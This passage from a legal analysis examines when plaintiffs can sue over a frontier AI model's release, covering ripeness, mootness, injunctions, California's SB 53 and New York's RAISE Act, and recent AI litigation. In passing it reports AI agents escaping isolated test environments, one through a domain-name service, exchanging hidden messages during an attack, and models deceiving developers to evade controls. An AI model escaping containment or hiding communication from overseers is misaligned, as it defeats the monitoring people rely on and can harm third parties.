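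Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, pointed out that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Hawaii, still lets a plaintiff get an injunction by raising only "serious questions" about who will win, if the balance of hardships tips sharply toward her. But she must also show that irreparable harm is likely, which is the hardest part for the patient.

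California's state courts are more flexible. They weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. When a law specifically allows the government to seek an injunction, such as through the attorney general, and the government will probably win, the courts presume, unless the defendant shows otherwise, that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

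In federal court, the patient could argue that the release itself is her irreparable injury. The developer has announced that it will publish Model M's weights on 15 June, so the release is likely, and nobody can reverse it. This argument may not work. A company whose trade secrets are about to become public can make it because the company has a right to keep them secret, but the patient has no right to keep Model M's weights private. The judge will therefore probably ask what harm their publication is likely to cause her.

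The patient has a better argument about the balance of hardships. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company halted some training for two weeks to improve its security. It describes the burden of the security work and research delays as great, but the company chose to accept it. The patient could point to this as evidence that a developer can survive a delay of a few weeks. Model M's developer would answer that choosing when to stop is much easier than obeying a schedule set by someone else, and that an order lasting until trial could keep the model off the market for years. The patient should therefore ask for a short delay with a definite end, such as 60 days for outside testing.

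The developer would argue that release serves the public interest because hospitals need capable models to find their own security flaws before criminals do. OpenAI has made this argument about its models. It has also said that other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar hacking abilities, which would make a delay less useful. Both arguments are stronger for a hosted release to approved users than for publishing the weights, because publishing them gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day.

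Finally, under federal rules, a judge who grants a preliminary injunction must require the plaintiff to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges have often set a small amount for environmental groups. But if a delay might cost Model M's developer millions of dollars a day, the patient couldn't afford to post even a fraction of that.

### Is the case over after the release?

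Suppose the judge refuses the injunction and the developer releases Model M on 15 June. The patient can no longer prevent the release, but the rest of her case may survive, because a case becomes moot only when a court can't give the plaintiff any effective help. In *Church of Scientology of California v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities had already obtained tapes that the church wanted to keep private. The Supreme Court let the church's appeal continue because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies, even though the invasion of privacy couldn't be undone.

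If Model M is hosted, the judge can order the developer to withdraw it, so the case is clearly not moot. If the weights are public, the judge can at least order the developer to take down its own copy. That might be enough to avoid mootness, although it would barely protect the patient.

Mootness becomes a bigger problem when the developer retires Model M and replaces it with a newer one. If the patient's request named only Model M, it would then become moot. A broader request can avoid this. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model while Hunt's case was pending, but the change made no difference because he had asked for an order covering OpenAI's products in general.

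### Does a series of models count as repetition?

Federal courts will decide an otherwise moot dispute if it is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The event has to be too short for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable expectation of facing the same treatment again.

In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a veteran-owned small business complained that the Department of Veterans Affairs had given contracts to other companies without first considering veteran-owned businesses. The other companies had finished the work by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The Court heard the case anyway, reasoning that two years was too short to complete judicial review and that Kingdomware would probably bid for similar contracts and lose them for the same reason.

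A frontier model easily meets the two-year standard, since even its whole period as its developer's flagship may be only a few months.

It is harder to say whether releasing the next model would be the same treatment. Model N will have different abilities and perhaps better safeguards, and the developer will say that each release is a new decision. The patient can cite *Federal Election Commission v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), in which an advocacy group had wanted to broadcast advertisements shortly before the 2004 election. The election was over, but the group planned to run similar advertisements in future, and the Supreme Court didn't require the new ones to match the old ones in every detail.

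Whether the suit comes too late will depend largely on what the patient says the developer did wrong. If she objects that Model M can break into her hospital's software, the problem may disappear with the next version. If she objects that the developer releases models with dangerous hacking abilities before any outsider has tested them, the same dispute will arise with each new model. But this broader complaint sounds more like an argument about policy, and judges have dismissed suits of that kind against OpenAI. She would do best to challenge a specific practice and use Model M as the example.

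This exception has two other limits. First, the Supreme Court explained in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that a plaintiff who had no standing when she filed can't rely on it. The patient therefore has to sue when her injury is already imminent, which probably means between 1 and 15 June. Second, some appeals courts refuse to apply the exception if the plaintiff never asked for an order to stop the event, because she can't blame the court's slowness for a problem she could have tried to avoid. The patient should therefore ask for that order even if she expects the court to refuse.

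If all this works, she will get a ruling perhaps three years after Model M's release. The ruling could set useful rules for the developer's later models, but it would not get her records back.

### When the developer pauses

A developer can also try to end a case by stopping the conduct the plaintiff complains about. Federal courts are suspicious of this, because a defendant could stop, get the case dismissed, and then start again.

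*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) shows how strict the rule is. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued the government for putting him on the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights. He said FBI agents had offered to take him off the list if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. The government removed him in 2016, and an official later declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, held that this did not make the case moot, because the government had to show that nobody could reasonably expect it to repeat the conduct. Its declaration didn't rule out relisting Fikre if he did similar things in the future, such as attending a particular mosque.

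Private companies have the same burden. Nike met it in 2013, when a smaller shoe company was challenging one of Nike's trademarks. Nike promised, unconditionally and irrevocably, not to sue the company over its existing designs or anything similar.

Unlike Nike's promise, OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 were temporary. In August the company described its first slowdown as temporary, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were safe to train. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the September pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed a security gap and had done more adversarial testing. On 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company said it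 had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced systems. If someone had already been suing OpenAI in federal court over unsafe training, neither pause would have made the case moot.

OpenAI could make a better argument from what it changed during the pauses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, which the company's strongest models had tried to break out of. If the plaintiff complained that OpenAI trained dangerous models on systems with a route to the internet, the company could say that it had permanently stopped doing so.

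A judge would have good reason to be cautious. OpenAI had also announced stronger isolation on 18 August, designed so that a single security failure wouldn't let a model reach the internet. Kahn reported that on 20 September an agent taking an information-search test got out through a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem properly since then, but under *Fikre* it would have to prove that.

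Who has the burden of proof depends on whether a developer pauses before or after it is sued. If it pauses before, the plaintiff has to show that it is likely to resume and that she will be harmed when it does, whereas if it pauses after, the developer has to show that it won't resume. A developer that expects a lawsuit therefore has a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to pause before the suit is filed. But developers that coordinate a pause may be sued for doing so. In the antitrust suit of September 2026, for example, subscribers complained that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

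Pausing a release can defeat a request for a preliminary injunction even if it doesn't make the case moot. Suppose the patient sues on 5 June, and on 10 June Model M's developer postpones the release without setting a new date. She can cite *Fikre* to argue that her case isn't moot. The developer will answer that it has never released Model M, so it has no conduct to stop, and that her claim is unripe again. Whoever is right, the judge will probably find that irreparable harm isn't likely in the next few weeks and deny the injunction. The patient should ask the judge to make the developer give her notice, perhaps 30 days, before it sets a new date. That would be a small burden on the developer if it really has no plans to release the model, and it would give her twice as long to prepare as she had the first time.

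## Which events before release could make a claim ripe?

An announced release date is the event most likely to make a suit against a release ripe, but it leaves the patient in the Model M example only 14 days. Earlier events would give her more time, but outsiders can't see most of them, and some show only that a model is large or capable, not that it is about to hurt anyone. The best early trigger is probably a breach of the developer's own published safety rules. The breach itself violates California law, so a judge doesn't have to predict a release, but the state's attorney general can use it much more easily than the patient can.

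A trigger is a definite event before release that might make a claim ripe. The table shows the number of days from each trigger to Model M's release on 15 June.

| Trigger | Is it definite? | Can outsiders learn of it in time? | Does it fix the facts a court needs? | Whose injury does it make imminent? | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Rarely | No, the model's abilities are still unknown | Nobody's | About 147 |
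| Test result crosses a danger level | Partly, it takes judgment | Only if the developer or an employee reveals it | Abilities yes, safeguards no | People the model could reach during internal use | 61 |
| Decision to start staff use | Yes | Only through a leak | Yes, for staff use | People the model could reach during internal use | 45 |
| Internal decision to release | Yes, but reversible | Only through a leak | Mostly | People the release would expose | More than 14 |
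| Safety report or safety case | Yes | Yes, once public | Partly, in summary | Nobody's by itself | Possibly none |
| Breach of the published framework | Yes, if the promise was specific | Usually through an employee | Yes, for the breach | The attorney general needs no injury | 45, if the developer skips a check before staff use |
| Incident during testing | Yes | Sometimes, through the victim | Yes, for that incident | The victim's, if it could happen again | Up to 61 |
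| Announced release date | Yes, until the developer changes it | Yes | Mostly | People the release would expose | 14 |

### What developers have to disclose

Policymakers face a similar timing problem. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's frontier AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call it an evidence dilemma. Early rules may lock in policies that don't work, and late ones may leave people exposed to serious risks. California responded by making developers produce more evidence. New York has copied much of the law. The governor signed the final text of its version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the duties don't begin until 1 January 2027.

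The comparison below uses California's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Public, with important changes published within 30 days | The same |
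| Report on a new model | Public, before or at the moment of release | The same |
| Risks of internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
| Critical safety incident | Confidential report within 15 days of discovery | Confidential report within 72 hours |
| Incident that threatens someone's life | Report to a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
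| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The public documents arrive late, because a developer can wait to publish its report on Model M until it releases the model. Both laws also exclude internal use and access for outside testers from their definitions of deployment, so neither activity requires a public report on the model.

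Under the incident rules, a "critical safety incident" generally requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. No one appears to have died or been hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, so it would probably count only if the agents' hidden messages fit that exception.

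The public can't read the reports either. According to CalMatters (2025), a records request won't produce them, and even the legislators who receive them may see redacted versions. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it will combine the incidents and leave out names. A plaintiff might use it to show that escapes from testing are common, but not to identify which developer to sue.

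### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which companies have to report. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Suppose Model M needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and its developer trains it at a steady pace for 90 days from 1 January. The model passes the threshold after 18 days, on 19 January, 147 days before its release.

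Under SB 53 the company counts as a frontier developer even earlier, because the definition covers anyone who has started a run and *intends* to use that much computing power. But the company doesn't have to tell anyone on either date. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, identifies only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. If specialists can't tell which companies meet the definition, the patient is unlikely to be able to.

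Crossing the training-compute threshold is the weakest of the triggers. Even if a plaintiff knew how much compute a model's training had used, a judge could infer from it that the model was large, but almost nothing about what the model could do to her. The threshold is also likely to change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone but the developer could check that a model meets the definition.

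### A test result above a danger level

Nine of the safety policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared in 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer promises to take extra measures. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind called them Critical Capability Levels and planned a safety review before any external launch of a model that reached one. It extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

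OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" during development, OpenAI also requires safeguards at that stage, "irrespective of deployment plans".

That last phrase makes a "Critical" result one of the three strongest triggers. Developers usually answer an early suit by arguing that they may never release the model. But a developer with this rule has already accepted that the model is dangerous enough to need special protection before anyone decides whether to release it. A hospital that fears an escape during testing could therefore argue that it is already at risk and that the release date is irrelevant.

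The public may also hear about such a result in time. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and announced this 11 days later, on 18 August. If Model M's developer announced the result of its 15 April test equally quickly, the patient would know on 26 April, five days before staff use and 50 days before the release. She would have more than three times as much notice of the release as the announcement of the release date gives her.

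The trigger is less useful for challenging the release itself. A "High" result gives the patient stronger evidence of danger, but it also means that OpenAI shouldn't release the model until it has better safeguards, so OpenAI can cite the result to show that release isn't imminent. The patient could reply that the hold isn't guaranteed, because OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework.

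A company may also cross a threshold without any particular model crossing it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that last autumn the company's draft prospectus for investors said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. An amended version on 10 November said the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated 9 November had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

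Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A judge would still struggle to say which model an order should cover. Plaintiffs also need to show that an injury is imminent, but Anthropic used "imminently" to describe faster research.

### The move from research to staff use

A developer's decision to let its staff use a model is probably the closest thing a private company has to final agency action. OpenAI's November account of its risk management describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. So there should be a dated decision and a file of evidence.

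The decision also has practical consequences. OpenAI keeps its frontier models off the internet during research. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in the risk, 日本時事新聞 reports.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and includes a section on the company's review before internal deployment. It claims that, for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely from external use than from internal use. A hospital that fears a model's escape would want to cite this claim in its complaint. Anthropic would respond that the report also argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

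Outsiders almost never hear about these decisions, and developers can reverse them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, paused access, and restored it in a limited form after making changes. A developer would cite this as proof that its process works and that a judge should not interfere, while a plaintiff would cite it as proof that a model can pass its tests and still misbehave in use. The plaintiff's reading is a little more useful in court, because a judge deciding on 1 May would have to rely on those tests.

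An internal decision to *release* Model M would make a suit against the release nearly as ripe as a public announcement would. If the developer made that decision on 20 May and the patient somehow found out that day, she would have 26 days.

### Safety reports and safety cases

SB 53 requires a large developer's report on a new model to include the release date, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report is useful to a judge, but the developer may not publish it until it releases the model.

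Developers sometimes publish before a release. Anthropic can issue risk reports without waiting for one, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on the reports' timing, redactions and external review. OpenAI has called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. A judge would therefore have a less rigorous document than the kind that supports a nuclear license.

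A report is better as evidence than as a trigger, because no one's injury gets any nearer when a company writes about it. The wording could matter a good deal, though. Anthropic argued in August that one severe form of hidden misalignment was "very unlikely" in its models and that catastrophic harm from it was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose those phrases meant 2% and 60%. The chance that such misalignment exists and that nothing prevents the harm would be:

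2% × 40% = 0.8%

That is much higher than the cancer risk that was enough for standing in the pesticide case, but still far short of what a plaintiff needs for a preliminary injunction. The percentages are invented, and a plaintiff who assigned her own percentages to a developer's adjectives would have to defend them.

### A broken safety promise

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes promises that would otherwise be voluntary legally binding, and a developer that breaks them can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

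Suppose Model M's developer promised in its framework to have an outside firm test the model's hacking abilities before staff used it, then let staff start using it on 1 May without the test. The violation is complete that day, so nobody has to guess whether the developer will release the model or what criminals might do with it. The Supreme Court said in the Ohio logging case that a claim about a skipped procedure "can never get riper", and the same reasoning fits here.

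California's attorney general doesn't need to show that anyone has been hurt. SB 53 itself provides only a money penalty, and $1 million wouldn't stop a company with revenue above $500 million. But the act leaves other legal remedies in place, and under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can forbid an unlawful business practice. The attorney general could ask for an order barring the developer from releasing the model or letting staff use it until the developer runs the test it promised. This is about the easiest order a judge could grant in any of these cases, because it is narrow, ends once the test is run, and enforces a requirement the developer wrote itself.

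The patient could also try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though it would be harder for her. Private plaintiffs can sometimes use that law to rely on a statute that gives them no right to sue. In 2013 the California Supreme Court let bank customers do this with a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it directly. The developer would answer that SB 53 reserves enforcement for the attorney general, and she could reply that those words cover only the civil penalty. Even if she won that argument, she would have to show that she lost money or property because of the skipped test.

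The promise also has to be specific and in the right document. OpenAI sets its "High" and "Critical" levels in the *Preparedness Framework*, but it wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules, where it explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The governance framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released, and internal use only "in some cases". So OpenAI could break a promise in the *Preparedness Framework* without necessarily violating SB 53, although a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be a violation.

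Such a dispute may also start too late to support a claim before release. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.3-Codex when a watchdog accused it of violating SB 53 with that model in February 2026.

### An incident during testing

A victim of a past attack, such as Hugging Face, has to show that another is likely before it can get an injunction.

Repeated incidents help make a claim ripe. Another OpenAI agent got online on 20 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes after that, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later. Judges are used to facts like these, and they don't need a theory of machine intelligence to ask why the job kept running for two and a half hours.

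The September incident seems to have done little harm, and OpenAI strengthened its isolation afterward, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the company was fixing the problem. But if a similar escape happened during Model M's tests on 15 April, a victim of the September incident would have a good case for an order requiring isolated testing. Her case for an order against the release would be weaker, because the public version may have safeguards that the test version lacks.

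### An announced release date

The 1 June announcement is still the event most likely to make a suit against the release ripe, for the same reasons that the patient's claim was probably ripe on that date under the fitness and hardship test.

However, a developer can withdraw a release date. OpenAI halted one model's roll-out in September 2026, according to the title of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A plaintiff who had sued over a particular release date would then have to be ready to return to court at short notice.

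The patient does best to rely on both the April test result, which shows that the model is dangerous, and the June announcement, which shows that the danger is close. If she learns of the test result on 26 April, she has 36 days to find an expert, write the complaint and collect evidence about the hospital's weaknesses, so she can file when the announcement comes on 1 June.

How long a plaintiff has to sue before release depends on whether the developer announces the model in advance. If the developer releases Model M without warning, her claim ripens only at release, leaving her no time to sue beforehand.

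### How would a plaintiff find out?

An employee is the most likely source for most of the early triggers. SB 53 protects some employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't protect an employee who tells the patient, her lawyer or a journalist. The person who warned the patient about the test result on 15 April may therefore have risked her job, while a colleague who took the same facts to the attorney general might have had legal protection.

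Whistleblower protection also depends on what employees report. The special protection for reports of catastrophic danger covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and it's unclear how many people that includes. The danger also has to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, so a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, as LawAI points out. California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including of SB 53. An engineer who saw the developer skip a promised test would therefore be better protected than one who only thought the model was dangerous. This is another advantage of treating a broken promise as the event that makes a claim ripe.

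Contractors and outside evaluators don't get this protection, although developers rely on both for safety testing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to LawAI, but an employee can also sue and ask for a quick injunction. New York dropped whistleblower protections from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general employment law may fill some of the gap because it can cover a serious danger to even one person.

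The attorney general can pass employees' reports and incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Private plaintiffs aren't on that list. The confidential system may work well for a state that wants to sue but do nothing for a hospital that doesn't know it is at risk.

Investor filings are public. Anyone who compared the two versions of Anthropic's prospectus could see that the company had changed its position on its research threshold, so a plaintiff's lawyer should read every amendment.

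Discovery, in which each side has to give the other relevant documents, is more thorough but much slower. In California a plaintiff can normally send her requests ten days after she serves the defendant with the lawsuit, and the defendant then has 30 days to answer. If the patient sued and served the developer on 1 June, the answers would be due on 11 July, 26 days after the release. If she had done so on 1 May, they would be due on 10 June, five days before it. A judge can shorten these periods, and a federal judge can also allow early discovery, but the patient would need some evidence to justify the hurry. California doesn't let people use discovery before a lawsuit to find out whether they have a claim.

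SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish under the act, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Those descriptions could save a plaintiff some time by showing her what to ask for.

### Would triggers punish honest developers?

Plaintiffs get a trigger from a company that tests its models carefully and publishes the results, but not from one that does neither. METR also examined the policies of NVIDIA and Cohere, which weren't among the nine developers with capability thresholds. Lawyers who would advise a developer to say less about risk could also recommend fewer thresholds, vaguer wording or less testing. OpenAI could also have kept quiet about Astra for longer than 11 days.

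This objection has some force, but a test result that makes a claim ripe doesn't prove that the developer did anything wrong, and the developer can still win by showing good safeguards. Federal evidence rules already address a similar problem. If a shop owner repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer can't use the repair to prove negligence, partly because people might otherwise leave steps broken. Judges could borrow that idea and use a published test result to decide when a case can start, without treating the publication as an admission of fault.

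SB 53 also makes it harder for a large developer to stay silent. The developer has to describe how it sets its thresholds, summarize its risk assessments by the day of release, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the act doesn't specify which dangers to test for or where to set the thresholds, so a cautious lawyer would still have plenty of room to limit what the developer discloses.

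The concern about discouraging honesty applies most to thresholds and least to release dates and incidents. A developer can't sell a model without releasing it, and it can't stop a victim from announcing an attack. Courts that share this concern could give the most weight to release dates and incidents and treat a threshold as supporting evidence.

### Can a developer move the line?

Developers write their own thresholds and often revise them. Anthropic's August report lists how its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous report. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out "Required Safeguards" for each AI Safety Level. By July 2026 the policy had moved those levels to an appendix and gave much more space to risk reports. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic keeps a public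 archive of goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified".

Some of these changes are surely sensible. People wrote the early thresholds before any model could reach them, and a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. A company may also still meet a threshold after revising it. Three months after listing its revised threshold for AI research, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold.

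SB 53 leaves a legal loophole by giving a large developer 30 days to publish and explain an important change to its framework. Model M's developer could weaken a promise on 1 June, release the model on 15 June, and publish the change on 1 July. Between release and publication, the patient and the attorney general would be comparing the developer's conduct with a promise it had already weakened.

The attorney general could reasonably answer that the act requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it, so a judge could hold the developer to the version that was public when it acted. On that reading, a secret change wouldn't excuse a skipped test. But the act doesn't settle the point, and a developer could argue that the 30-day period allows a change to take effect before the public sees it.

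A judge could apply the danger threshold that was in force on the day of the test. If Model M's developer raised its threshold on 20 April, five days after a bad result, the result would still count as crossing the earlier threshold. The developer would then have to explain why it changed the threshold that week.

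## Can a law or a government decision create the moment to sue?

A new law can give an AI developer a ripe claim before anyone enforces it, but it rarely does the same for the people it protects. Under *Abbott*, companies can sue early over a rule that governs them, while people who fear a model usually have no rule or official decision to challenge. A licensing law would give them a decision to challenge, because the government would have to approve each release. They would still have to show that the release threatened them personally.

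### One statute, two positions

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", such as when an AI system unlawfully disfavors some applicants for jobs or loans. From 30 June 2026, developers of systems used for such decisions would have had to take reasonable care to protect people and disclose known risks. xAI, which develops the Grok models and has since been renamed SpaceXAI, sued the state's attorney general on 9 April 2026, 82 days before the Act was due to take effect.

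xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the company didn't have to break the law first. Employers and mortgage brokers could use Grok, so the Act would cover it. The attorney general had not said he would leave the company alone, and each violation could cost $20,000. xAI cited *Susan B. Anthony List*, and on these facts it had a strong argument.

To show that it was suing the right person, xAI also pointed out that only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which ruled out private suits. So although the company could sue over the Act before it applied to anybody, a Coloradan whom a lender's AI had unfairly turned down couldn't have sued under it. Older discrimination laws might have helped her.

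No judge has ruled on xAI's argument about timing, because Colorado agreed to wait. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Three days later, a magistrate judge approved a joint request to suspend enforcement (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). The attorney general may not penalize or investigate anything that happens until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules.

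The pause, which xAI obtained in 18 days and before the Act was in force, also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. This mattered because Colorado repealed the Act on 14 May and replaced it with one that applies from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the new rules on 26 October.

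### A credible threat in California, a late suit in Minnesota

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their AI systems. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a limited summary the next day. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the state had not enforced the law or explained how much detail it wanted. The law has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce it.

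The state argued that xAI had no standing. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the federal trial judge disagreed because xAI plainly didn't want to disclose any more and the state wouldn't rule out enforcement. The ruling that xAI could sue came 65 days after it filed, compared with the 134 days Hunt waited to learn that he couldn't.

But the judge refused a preliminary injunction. xAI had argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets, but it wrote mostly about what AI companies in general might want to hide and didn't explain what was special about its own datasets. It also argued that the law was too vague, but relied partly on situations it hadn't said it was in. These problems resemble a lack of fitness, and they hurt xAI even though it had already established standing. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI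 would win on free speech, but that wasn't enough for an injunction.

xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Developers can also sue too late. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn pictures of clothed people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the governor signed the law. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, reports that the judge refused an emergency order because the delay suggested that the harm wasn't immediate. On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had not been diligent. xAI appealed.

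A developer can easily avoid this mistake, since a state announces when it has passed a law and when the law takes effect, but the patient who fears Model M can't sue sooner over a release she hasn't heard about.

### Customers and the June directive

A government decision can also injure a company's customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

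Officials worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the problem. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Anthropic thought the weaknesses exposed by the workaround were minor and that other public models could find them too.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Thubron adds that those developers remained locked out even after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with nationality checks.

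The directive was addressed to Anthropic, but Legion could describe a loss of its own that had already begun, so it didn't have to predict what a criminal or a model might do. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute.

Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, says the suit ended after access returned. The episode lasted 18 days, too short for almost any court to review. Legion might have relied on the exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly to be reviewed, but once it had its models back, it had little reason to keep paying lawyers.

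Legion told the court that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". If the patient asked a judge to delay Model M, the developer's customers could make the same argument against her.

Anthropic had more success against the Pentagon, which labeled it a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Anthropic sued in March, and in August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in an appeals court in Washington.

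| Suit | Government act | Filed | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Colorado | AI Act, due to apply from 30 June 2026 | 82 days before | Enforcement suspended by agreement; replacement law applies from 1 January 2027 |
| xAI v. California | AB 2013, in force from 1 January 2026 | 3 days before | Injunction refused; appeal argued on 18 November 2026 |
| xAI v. Minnesota | Ban on nude-image tools, in force from 1 August 2026 | 5 days before | Injunction refused for delay; appeal filed |
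| Legion v. United States | Directive of 12 June 2026 | 11 days after | Dropped after the government lifted the restriction |
| Anthropic v. Pentagon | Supply chain label of early 2026 | March 2026 | Anthropic won in August; separate case pending at that time |

These companies could point to a particular government act, though that didn't guarantee an injunction. In the California appeal, people who worry about frontier models mostly took part by supporting the state. Nearly 30 groups and individuals signed one brief on the state's side, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

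### Is the federal framework something to challenge?

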